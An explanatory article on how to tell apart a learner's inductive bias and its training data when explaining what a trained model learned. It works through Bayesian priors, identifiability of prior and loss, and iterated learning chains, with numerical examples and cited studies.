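# Separating a learner's inductive bias from its training data when explaining what a model learned

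## What has to be separated: the learner, the data and the behaviour

A trained machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training data and on the learner. The learner is everything that turns the data into a model: the architecture (how the model's parts connect), the initial weights (the parameter values before training), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts those values), the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and the stopping rule. Changing the data usually changes the model, and changing the learner can too, even when the data is held fixed. Explaining a model's behaviour therefore means working out what came from the data and what came from the learner. The learner's contribution is called its inductive bias.

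In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). For whole models, inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well. The word doesn't imply prejudice or error here. A learner without any bias would be useless, as a small example shows.

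### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose the task is to learn a true-or-false rule over three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is itself true or false. The inputs combine in eight ways, so a complete rule is a table with eight rows, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Now give the learner the answers for five rows. The answer is true when A and B are both true (whatever C is), and false when all three are false, when only B is true and when only C is true. Three rows remain open, and since each could go either way, 2³ = 8 rules fit the five answers perfectly. Here are three of them:

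| Rule | Only A true | A and C true | B and C true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | true | true | false |
| At least two inputs true | false | true | true |
| A and B both true | false | false | false |

On each open row, four of the eight rules give true and four give false. So the five answers don't help predict the other three, and a learner with no preference among the eight rules could only reproduce the five it was given. More data doesn't remove the problem unless the data cover every row. With twenty inputs there are 1,048,576 rows, and a million different labelled examples still leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules that fit.

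This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems, which Gordon and desJardins summarise. No learner does better than any other when results are averaged uniformly over all possible problems. In the example, any guess about an open row is right under exactly half of the surviving rules. The theorems still allow one learner to beat another on the problems that actually turn up, and a bias can be good or bad for those problems. Gordon and desJardins give the example of a learner that has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If the learner favours descriptions based on size and colour, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable. Both conclusions fit both examples, but a small blue sphere will show that the first is wrong.

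### Where a neural network's bias comes from

Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches them. A neural network's bias is harder to locate because nobody writes it down as a list of preferences, and it comes from several parts of the learner at once.

Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so what it learns about a pen stroke in one corner carries over to the others. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave networks five examples each of twenty handwritten characters. After 200 training steps from random weights, the convolutional network reached 73.6% accuracy, while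 a plain multilayer network, which doesn't share filters across positions, reached 28.5%. Initial weights also matter. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network with specially prepared initial weights learned a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture otherwise needed about 20,000.

The optimiser, which searches for weights that score well, can also affect what a network learns. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network's objective has many low points, and that different optimisers can end up in different ones. If there were only one lowest point, the choice of optimiser would affect only how quickly training reached it. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on the same artificial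 data with two different optimisers. The task was to separate two classes of points using two informative features. Plain gradient descent, which moves the weights straight downhill, relied on one feature and drew a straight boundary between the classes. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, used both features and drew a bent boundary.

A training set is ambiguous when it fits two rules equally well, so the learner's bias determines which rule it learns. English questions provide an example. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) to the front. Both rules give "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus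 who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on such a set. Networks trained to predict every word of the statement and the question in turn chose the right auxiliary for the new sentences about 75% of the time, averaged over five runs. When only the predicted question was scored, and nothing else changed, the average never got above 60% at any network size they tried. On English questions, then, changing which words counted towards the score changed the rule that the network learned. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, scoring only the predicted output could do as well as scoring every word.

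In the same experiment, the bias the network appeared to have depended on when training stopped. It got only about 5% of the new sentences right after 9,000 training steps, but roughly 75% by the end of training at 300,000 steps. It had mastered sentences of the trained kinds long before the end, so someone who stopped as soon as the training task looked solved would have reported that the learner prefers the linear rule.

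Comparing architectures can mislead in a similar way. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 and changed only where the network applies layer normalisation, a step that rescales its internal signals. Four variants reached the same kind of solution at very different times, and another had not generalised after 10,000 passes through the data. If training had been short, a difference in speed would have looked like a difference in the rule learned.

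The last source is the input encoding. A tokeniser cuts text into chunks from a fixed vocabulary before a language model receives it, so "hello" may arrive as one chunk or as "he" and "llo". An ideal model would give the word the same probability either way. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, estimate that in models with 850 million parameters, giving a string of characters its own chunk makes it about 2.7 times as probable on average. In small models the factor can be as high as 17.

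### Bayes' rule, and the prior as a stand-in for bias

Probability theory has a compact way of separating what the data contribute from what was there before. Call a candidate account of how the data arose a hypothesis, h, and call the data d. Then Bayes' rule is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration and makes the results add up to 1. P(h) is the prior, the probability a Bayesian learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data.

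In the three-input example, the likelihood of the five answers is 1 under each of the eight rules that fit and 0 under the other 248, which are ruled out. The eight likelihoods are equal and cancel, so the learner's relative preferences among those rules are unchanged. If its prior was 6% for "same as A" and 2% for "at least two inputs true", it still favours the simpler rule by three to one. This makes the prior a natural formal counterpart to inductive bias. The observed data enter the formula only through the likelihood, so when several hypotheses fit equally well, only the prior distinguishes them.

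A Bayesian prior is still only a stand-in for a network's inductive bias. A neural network contains no list of hypotheses with probabilities, so a researcher who describes it in Bayesian terms has to choose the hypotheses. For one of their grammar tasks, Ahuja and colleagues wrote down hierarchical and linear grammars and gave simpler grammars a higher prior. They found that transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule on data sets where a hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior. This is a correlation between the transformers' behaviour and a separate calculation that used a prior the researchers chose.

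Not every part of a learner corresponds to the prior in a Bayesian description. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, behaves much like a prior in favour of small weights. The objective also belongs to the learner, but it appears in the likelihood because it helps determine which data the hypothesis must account for (every word, or only the words of the question). This mismatch between the formula and the network also affects methods for recovering a prior from behaviour, such as iterated learning, in which each learner trains on data produced by the one before.

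### Where the learner ends and the data begin

Everything so far has assumed a line between the learner and the data, but for modern language models that line can reasonably be drawn in more than one place. Developers usually pretrain these models on a large body of general text. They may then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Users can also put worked examples in a prompt, and in-context learning is the model's use of those examples without any change to its weights.

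| Situation | Part of the learner | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | random initial weights | all the training text |
| Fine-tuning | weights shaped by the pretraining text | the fine-tuning set |
| Prompting | weights shaped by all earlier training | the examples in the prompt |

Whether a preference counts as inductive bias or as an effect of data can depend on where we draw the line between the learner and its data. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) review experiments on the question task in which networks trained from scratch failed to follow the hierarchical rule, while some pretrained networks followed it after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. The pretrained networks' preference for that rule can correctly be attributed to either source. If the learner is the network just before fine-tuning, the preference is an inductive bias, because the fine-tuning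 examples fit both rules. But it comes from data if the learner is the network with random weights, because the networks acquired the preference from pretraining text.

Researchers disagree about whether a learner's inductive bias includes what it has already learned. Mueller and Linzen count a network's earlier learning as part of its bias, whereas Gordon and desJardins don't call background knowledge a bias at all. Ahuja and colleagues avoided the question by training from scratch, so that no earlier exposure to language could be mistaken for a property of the learner. Even if pretraining counts as part of the bias, the learner and the data still have to be separated, because a pretrained model's bias depends on both. In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, simple child-directed speech produced a hierarchical bias with about a tenth as much text as web pages or Wikipedia required, and the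 number of layers in the network mattered more than their width.

Data can also get into parts of the learner that look like design choices. A tokeniser's vocabulary, for example, comes from counts over a body of text. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a transformer's activation functions, the simple curves it applies to its internal signals, to a particular data set. They then froze the curves and trained new models with them. The curves are part of the new models' architecture, but they also summarise the data they were fitted to in just 128 numbers. On all seven data sets tested, curves fitted to the same data set improved results.

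### Why "how much" needs a comparison

A researcher can't tell from a single trained model how much of its behaviour is due to the learner and how much to the data, because the model is the result of both acting together. The researcher can measure how the behaviour changes when a different learner is trained on the same data, or the same learner on different data.

Lesci and colleagues define the effect of giving "hello" its own chunk as the model's log-probability for the word, minus the log-probability the model would have given it if the vocabulary had lacked that chunk. Only one of those two models exists, so the difference has to be estimated. Comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would give a biased estimate, because tokenisers tend to include frequent strings, which are easier to predict anyway. But common tokenisers rank candidate chunks and keep a fixed number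 from the top. Chunks just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so Lesci and colleagues use the jump in probability at the cutoff to estimate the effect of inclusion.

The grammar experiments allow a more direct comparison because they changed the objective and the data separately. Switching the objective on the same sentences changed which rule the network learned. Keeping the objective and changing the data made the network follow the hierarchical rule more reliably. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only that rule to the original 100,000, the network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, whereas with the original data it had reached about 75% on average by the end of training. These results measure the effect of each change with the rest held fixed, but not what percentage of the behaviour is due to the learner.

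The effect of a change to the learner may depend on the training data. Teney and colleagues compared two standard activation functions, GeLU and ReLU, and found that GeLU did better on natural language and computer code, while ReLU did better on mathematics questions. Activation functions fitted to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. The models were small, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones. But if the same change to the learner helps on one data set and hurts on another, its contribution has to be reported separately for each data set.

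Anyone attributing a behaviour to the learner or the data must therefore first specify three things. The first is the behaviour, which must differ between the competing solutions. Overall test error is often too coarse a measure. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) argues from work on financial time series that the optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable. The second is the boundary, the point in the model's history after which training material counts as data. The third is the comparison, the other learner or data set against which the result is compared. For the walrus sentences, the behaviour could be the first word of the question when the subject carries a relative clause, the boundary could be a start from random weights, and the comparison could be between two objectives applied to the same training sentences.

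## Splitting a behaviour into prior and likelihood

If a learner follows Bayes' rule, its preference between two hypotheses splits exactly into a part from the prior and a part from the data. Take a learner that has to choose between rule A and rule B. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

P(A | d) ÷ P(B | d) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(d | A) ÷ P(d | B)]

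The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each rule. Suppose the learner starts out favouring A by 4 to 1, and the data are eight times as probable under B as under A. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 8, and the posterior odds are 4 to 8, or 1 to 2, so the learner now favours B.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds. The prior contributes two doublings towards A and the data contribute three towards B, so the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and the learner favours B by 2 to 1.

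Probabilities don't add up in this way. Start from even odds, where A has a probability of 0.5, and bring in the prior and the data one at a time:

| Order | Start | After one step | After both | Change due to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, then data | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | +0.30 |
| Data, then prior | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.33 | +0.22 |

The final probability is the same whether the prior or the likelihood is applied first, but the prior's share of the change depends on the order. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the same change in log odds moves a probability less when it is already near either limit. In log odds, the prior adds 2 in either order, but its contribution still can't be given as a percentage of the result, because +2 is not a share of −1.

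With ambiguous data the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the prior's term is left. How much the learner's choices reveal about that prior depends on how it makes them. A sampler picks each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior, so with prior odds of 4 to 1 for A, it picks A 80% of the time. A maximiser picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, so it would pick A every time, whether the odds were 4 to 1 or 1.1 to 1.

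### Counting a prior in coin flips

Some tasks ask for a number, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The hypotheses are now all the values from 0 to 1, and a convenient family of priors over them is the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has its mean at a ÷ (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value is equally plausible, while Beta(5, 5) is a hump centred on one half. After k heads in n flips, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads:

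posterior mean = w × [a ÷ (a + b)] + (1 − w) × [k ÷ n], where w = (a + b) ÷ (a + b + n)

A Beta(5, 5) prior therefore carries as much weight as ten flips. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the prior's weight w is 0.5, and the posterior mean of 0.65 is midway between the prior mean of 0.5 and the observed share of 0.8. After 72 heads in 90 flips, the observed share is still 0.8, but w has dropped to 0.1 and the posterior mean is 0.77.

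In this case the two parts add without logarithms, and the prior's weight is a percentage that depends on the amount of data. The same prior accounts for half of the estimate after ten flips and a tenth of it after ninety.

### Two learners with the same answers

A second learner starts from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior but counts each flip as one fifth of a flip, perhaps because it treats successive flips as dependent. Its posterior mean is (1 + k/5) ÷ (2 + n/5). Multiplying the top and bottom by five gives (5 + k) ÷ (10 + n), which is the posterior mean of the learner with the Beta(5, 5) prior.

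| | Full-count learner | Discounting learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Weight of each flip | 1 | 1/5 |
| Mean after 8 heads in 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation after 8 heads in 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Mean after 72 heads in 90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation after 72 heads in 90 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

If both learners report their posterior means, no sequence of flips will distinguish them, but they are cautious for different reasons. The full-count learner is cautious because its prior favours coins that are close to fair. The discounting learner's prior favours no kind of coin, and it is cautious because it gives the flips little weight. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether the caution came from the prior or the likelihood.

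The learners do differ in how certain they are, and their answers would show this if they are samplers. After 8 heads in 10 flips, repeated answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the full-count learner and 0.21 for the discounting learner. Answers given before any flips would also distinguish them, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.29 respectively.

This test also assumes that each answer is a single draw from the posterior. If a discounting learner instead reported the average of four draws, its answers after 8 heads in 10 would have a standard deviation of 0.107, almost the same as the full-count learner's 0.104. So the spread of the answers helps identify the prior only if the researcher already knows how the learner turns its posterior into an answer.

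### Trading the prior against the loss

The usual way to describe that last step is with a loss function, which gives the cost of each possible error. (Machine-learning researchers also use "loss" for the objective of training, which is a different thing.) The learner gives whichever answer has the lowest expected cost under its posterior. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that the prior, the likelihood and the loss enter this calculation only as a product:

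expected cost of an answer ∝ Σ P(d | h) × P(h) × loss(h, answer)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. If the prior is multiplied by some positive function of h and the loss is divided by the same function, every term stays the same, and so does the best answer. The likelihood can take part in the exchange as well.

The trade is easy to see with two rules, A and B. A learner with prior odds of 4 to 1 for A, and equal penalties for both mistakes, picks A unless the data favour B by more than 4 to 1. A learner with even prior odds makes the same choices if the penalty for wrongly rejecting A is four times the penalty for wrongly rejecting B. In the coin example, a maximiser with a Beta(6, 6) prior reports the peak of its posterior, which is again (5 + k) ÷ (10 + n).

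*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) notes that in movement tasks, the loss function can include effort as well as missing the target. A throw that lands short could then reflect either a belief that targets are usually close or a reluctance to throw hard.

Researchers get around the problem by restricting what the parts can be. Acerbi and colleagues list three ways to do this: deriving the likelihood from a model of sensory noise, assuming that people adopt the costs built into the experiment's rewards, or measuring one of the parts separately. To test how well such restrictions work, they simulated observers with known priors and tried to recover those priors from the responses.

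In a timing task, the simulated observer had to reproduce the interval between two flashes. With 500 trials on intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and 500 on intervals of 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, the recovered priors had roughly the right mean but were too narrow. The analysis did not cleanly separate noise in perceiving the interval from noise in the hand movement. Running 1,000 trials on one range helped only slightly, and encouraging the observer to adopt a narrower loss function made recovery considerably worse. Measuring the movement noise in a separate experiment mostly solved the problem.

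Recovery went much better in a speed-perception task with high-contrast and low-contrast stimuli. Acerbi and colleagues recovered the observer's expectation of slow speeds quite accurately, even without assuming that the observer knows how noisy its own senses are. The discounting learner misjudges its evidence in this way, so the exact cancellation in the coin example shouldn't be taken as typical. However, the speed result depended on restricting the noise and the loss to particular families of curves.

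### When the parts can be recovered

A 2025 preprint, *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, reports a more optimistic result, a proof that the parts of a Bayesian model can in principle be recovered under broad conditions, though reliable recovery often needs data at several noise levels. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) set out the argument and its conditions in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*.

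In a typical perception task, a person sees a tilted bar and reports its angle. The person's internal signal is a smooth function of the angle plus random noise. Where the function is steeper relative to the noise, the person perceives angles more precisely. The Fisher information, J, measures this precision.

J can be found first, by comparing the responses to two neighbouring angles. The less they overlap, the higher the precision, whatever the loss function is. If the loss is known to be squared error, the prior then follows from the bias, meaning the average gap between the reported angle and the true one. When the noise is small,

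bias = (1 ÷ J) × (slope of the log prior) + (slope of 1 ÷ J)

The bias is measurable and J is known, so the slope of the log prior is the only unknown. That slope gives the log prior odds between neighbouring angles, so this is the earlier log-odds split applied to a continuous scale.

An unknown loss function brings the ambiguity back. Suppose the cost of an error is the error raised to some power p. With only one noise level, a model with prior 1 and power p₁ fits as well as a model with power p₂ and

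prior 2 ∝ prior 1 × J^((p₂ − p₁) ÷ 4)

Suppose J is twice as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones, and the person's true loss is squared error. A researcher who assumed a sixth-power loss would fit the data just as well, but would multiply the prior by J^((6 − 2) ÷ 4) = J and conclude that the person expects vertical bars, relative to diagonal ones, twice as strongly as they really do.

Measuring the bias at a second noise level is usually enough to identify which pair of prior and loss explains it. Under different pairs, the bias changes differently as the noise grows, so at most one pair fits the data at both levels. The researcher doesn't need to know how large the noise is at either level. In simulations, using four noise levels instead of one sometimes helped more than doubling the number of trials.

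Hahn and colleagues also tried this on existing data from people who had judged tilted patterns shown for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5. When the 2,000 trials combined two exposure times with very different precision, the gap could exceed 20.

Their theorem covers all models except a set that is vanishingly small in a mathematical sense, but that set includes a very common model of time perception. In this model, errors grow in proportion to the interval, and the prior is lognormal, or bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Varying the noise level then cannot separate the prior from the loss, however many levels the experiment includes. In a simulation, Hahn and colleagues separated them by first exposing the observer to a different mix of intervals, which changed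 its prior.

Response noise doesn't affect the theorem if it is symmetric and constant in size. In the timing task of Acerbi and colleagues, response noise grew with the interval, as perceptual noise did, which helps explain why response noise caused so much trouble there.

The coin learners meet some of the theorem's conditions and break others:

| Condition | Coin learners |
|---|---|
| One continuous quantity within fixed limits | Met: the chance of heads |
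| Smooth, positive prior and precision | Met away from 0 and 1 |
| At least two noise levels | Met: 10 flips and 90 flips |
| Loss is a power of the error | Met: the posterior mean minimises squared error |
| Small Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise | Only approximately, after many flips |
| Learner's likelihood matches the true noise | Met by the full-count learner only |

The last condition matters most for telling the two learners apart. A researcher who assumed that both learners count every flip in full and report their posterior means would recover a Beta(5, 5) prior from each. That prior would be correct only for the full-count learner, but the model would fit both perfectly. Adding more noise levels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two learners agree at every number of flips. The Beta(6, 6) maximiser is a further problem because it counts every flip in full and still agrees with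 both learners at every number of flips. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of heads doesn't have Gaussian noise.

Hahn and colleagues also exclude models in which the hypotheses are discrete or have many dimensions. The choice between the linear and hierarchical rules for English questions is discrete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Outside the tasks the theorem covers, researchers tend to rely on assumptions. *PriorProbe* (2026), a paper about people's priors for facial expressions, describes one common approach of assuming the same fixed likelihood for everyone and using ambiguous or noisy stimuli to increase the prior's influence. It also concludes that methods for jointly and uniquely identifying an individual's prior and likelihood are still lacking, even for simple inference tasks.

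### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

If several priors can explain the same answers, it's fair to ask whether a Bayesian model explains anything. Psychologists argued about this at length. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love complained that Bayesian models of the mind are largely unconstrained. They wrote that the models' assumptions about the environment generally don't rest on measurements, and that researchers rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task.

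*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless something constrains the prior, the likelihood and the utility function (a loss function with its sign reversed). For example, a modeller can give every possible data set its own hypothesis and make the data set possible only under that hypothesis. The modeller can then set the loss so that whatever the learner did is the best response to that hypothesis. This model reproduces any behaviour, but it predicts nothing about data sets the learner hasn't yet encountered.

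In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that, in practice, modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the models become unfalsifiable. They also argued that simpler non-Bayesian theories usually predict the data about as well.

Defenders rejected this description of their work. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied to Jones and Love that Bayesian researchers do pay close attention to the structure of the environment and do compare rival models. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) objected that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use the models and hadn't tested the framework against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that a model's success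 is still weak evidence for its particular prior and likelihood, because another pair would quite likely do just as well. Marcus and Davis (2013) added case studies in which the reported fit of a probabilistic model depended on choices made after the fact.

The coin example suggests that "unfalsifiable" is too strong. Suppose a researcher commits in advance to a Beta prior, to counting every flip fully, and to answers equal to the posterior mean. An answer of 0.5 before any flips and 0.65 after 8 heads in 10 then fix the prior as Beta(5, 5). The model then predicts 0.77 after 72 heads in 90, and an answer of 0.70 would refute it. The researcher could still make the model fit that answer by changing the shape of the prior afterwards, which is the practice Bowers and Davis object to.

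But their point about rival pairs still holds. The discounting learner passes the same test, so the test can rule out a model but can't show that a model that passes has the right prior. The same applies to the prior over grammars that Ahuja and colleagues chose, since a different prior and likelihood together might have matched their transformers equally well.

The most useful reply to the objection is to fit the prior on one task and use it unchanged to predict behaviour on another. Acerbi and colleagues mention this approach, called Bayesian transfer, as one way to constrain a model. For the coin, a researcher could fit the model to the learners' estimates and then ask each learner, before any flips, for a range that it is 90% sure contains the chance of heads. The fitted Beta(5, 5) prior predicts a range of about 0.25 to 0.75. The full-count learner would give that range, but the discounting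 learner would answer 0.05 to 0.95, showing that the split was wrong for that learner.

Transfer requires the prior to stay the same from one task to the next, which is doubtful for people. When Hahn and colleagues analysed the tilted-pattern data, the prior they recovered was close to uniform, like the distribution of angles in the experiment, whereas the precision of perception matched the distribution of angles in ordinary scenes. People may therefore have picked up the prior during the experiment, in which case it needn't carry over to the next one. A failed prediction could then mean either that the split was wrong or that the prior had changed. With neural networks, a researcher can start each task from the same prior by restoring the same initial weights.

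## Recovering a prior by iterated learning

To fit a prior to a learner's answers, a researcher has to make assumptions about the likelihood and about how the learner turns its posterior into an answer. In iterated learning, the researcher instead gives each learner's output to the next learner as training data, repeating this until the original data no longer affect the result. Under certain conditions, the learners then pick each hypothesis with its prior probability.

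The procedure is older than its use for measuring priors. In *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) traces it to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Simon Kirby simulated languages passing from speaker to speaker in the same way. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) then worked out what happens when every learner in the chain follows Bayes' rule.

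Each generation of a chain has four steps:

1. A learner receives some data.
2. It picks a hypothesis about how the data arose.
3. It produces new data from that hypothesis.
4. The new data, and nothing else, go to a fresh learner with the same prior.

### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose the learners consider two hypotheses, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner receives one datum, either "a" or "b". The probability of "a" is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. By Bayes' rule, a learner that receives "a" gives A a posterior of 0.56 ÷ 0.62 = 0.903, and a learner that receives "b" gives A a posterior of 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 0.368. Each learner samples its hypothesis from its posterior, so these are also the probabilities that it picks A.

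Now take a learner that has picked B. It produces "a" 20% of the time and "b" 80% of the time, so the next learner picks A with probability

0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475

If the learner has picked A instead, the next learner picks B with probability

0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.632 = 0.204

Each learner's choice depends on the previous learner's hypothesis but not on any earlier ones. The hypotheses therefore form a Markov chain, and the probabilities of moving from one hypothesis to another describe it completely.

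If 1,000 of these chains run side by side, with 700 learners holding A and 300 holding B, then about 700 × 0.204 = 143 chains move from A to B in the next generation, and about 300 × 0.475 = 143 move from B to A. Individual chains keep switching, but the totals stay at 700 and 300. This 70/30 split is the chain's stationary distribution, and it equals the prior. With two hypotheses, A's share is also the probability of moving from B to A divided by the sum of the two probabilities of moving, or 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.204) = 0.70.

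Chains that start anywhere else approach the same split:

| Generations after the first learner | Probability of A if the first learner holds A | Probability of A if the first learner holds B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.701 | 0.698 |

The distance to 0.70 shrinks each generation by the same factor, which is 1 − 0.475 − 0.204, or about 0.32.

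### Why the chain settles at the prior

The agreement with the prior doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, give a short proof for any finite set of hypotheses. Suppose that the current learner's hypothesis h already follows the prior, P(h). The probability that the next learner picks some hypothesis h′ is then

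Σ_d Σ_h P(h′ | d) × P(d | h) × P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) × P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h′) × P(h′) = P(h′)

The first step sums over h, which gives the overall probability of the data, P(d). The next step uses Bayes' rule to replace P(h′ | d) × P(d) with P(d | h′) × P(h′). The last step sums over all possible data sets, whose probabilities under h′ add up to 1, leaving P(h′). So if one generation follows the prior, the next one does too.

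This shows that the prior is a stationary distribution, but not that a chain starting elsewhere will converge to it. A standard theorem guarantees convergence if the chain can eventually get from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Samplers can't get caught in such a cycle, because a hypothesis always keeps some posterior probability given the data it produces, so the next learner could pick it again. Convergence therefore only requires that the chain can get from every hypothesis to every other.

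Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result informally. The first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior affects the choice in every generation. The influence of those data fades over many generations, and the prior is the only distribution that further rounds of learning leave unchanged.

A chain of samplers carries out Gibbs sampling, an existing statistical method for drawing from the joint distribution of several quantities by redrawing one at a time, given the current values of the others. Here the quantities are a hypothesis h and a data set d, with joint probability P(d | h) × P(h). Each sampler redraws the hypothesis given the data when it learns, and redraws the data given the hypothesis when it produces data for the next learner. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on this correspondence to run chains of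 prompts on a language model.

The Gibbs reading also implies that, once the chain has settled, each data set appears with probability P(d), which is its probability under each hypothesis, averaged over the prior. In the example, "a" appears in 62% of generations. This result is useful when a researcher can observe what a learner produces but not which hypothesis it has picked.

### What affects the speed

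The starting data affect only how far the chain starts from the prior. The first learner in the example picks A with probability 0.903 if it receives "a" and 0.368 if it receives "b". Four generations later, both probabilities round to 0.70.

The amount of data each learner passes on has a much larger effect on speed. The next table gives the results of the two-hypothesis calculation for learners that receive one, five or ten data points drawn independently from the previous learner's hypothesis.

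| Data points per generation | Chance of moving from B to A | Chance of moving from A to B | Factor by which the distance shrinks | Long-run share of A | Generations to close 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.204 | 0.321 | 0.70 | about 4 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.70 | about 20 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.946 | 0.70 | about 83 |

With ten data points, a learner can usually tell which hypothesis its predecessor held, so the chain rarely switches hypotheses. But the ratio of the two switching probabilities stays at 7 to 3.

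More data weaken the prior's influence within each generation, as they normally do. The chain then needs more generations for the prior to take effect, but the long-run result is the same.

Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in a simulation with 260 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was a language that assigned one of four utterances to each of four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, meaning that each part of an utterance stood for part of the meaning, and the other 256 covered every possible assignment. The prior gave half its probability to the four compositional languages. Over 10,000 generations, each language's frequency closely matched its prior probability, whether learners received one, three or ten examples. With ten examples, a single language could persist for hundreds of generations. When Griffiths and Kalish cut the compositional languages' combined prior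 to 1%, those languages became rare. For samplers, the number of examples changes only how fast the chain reaches the prior. Earlier work had instead suggested that languages become compositional because each learner hears only a limited sample, which favours languages that are easy to learn from few examples.

The end point is independent of sample size only if the set-up stays the same from one generation to the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, for learners who fit straight-line relationships, a suitable sequence of sample sizes can keep the chain's average close to the first learner's indefinitely. The two-hypothesis chain can behave similarly. If the first generation receives ten data points and each later generation receives one more than the last, the chain slows so quickly that more than three quarters of the initial distance always remains.

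### What the theorem requires

The proof requires all learners in the chain to share the same prior, P(h). A researcher can meet this requirement with networks by using the same learner and restoring the same distribution of initial weights each time. It is harder to meet with people. Smith notes that most models and experiments assume learners have identical biases, and that what happens in mixed groups is still an open question.

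The likelihood must also match the way the data are produced. The proof uses P(d | h) twice, first when a learner produces data and again, inside Bayes' rule, when the next learner interprets them. The algebra works only if the two probabilities are the same. The discounting learner from the coin example breaks this condition because it gives each flip too little weight.

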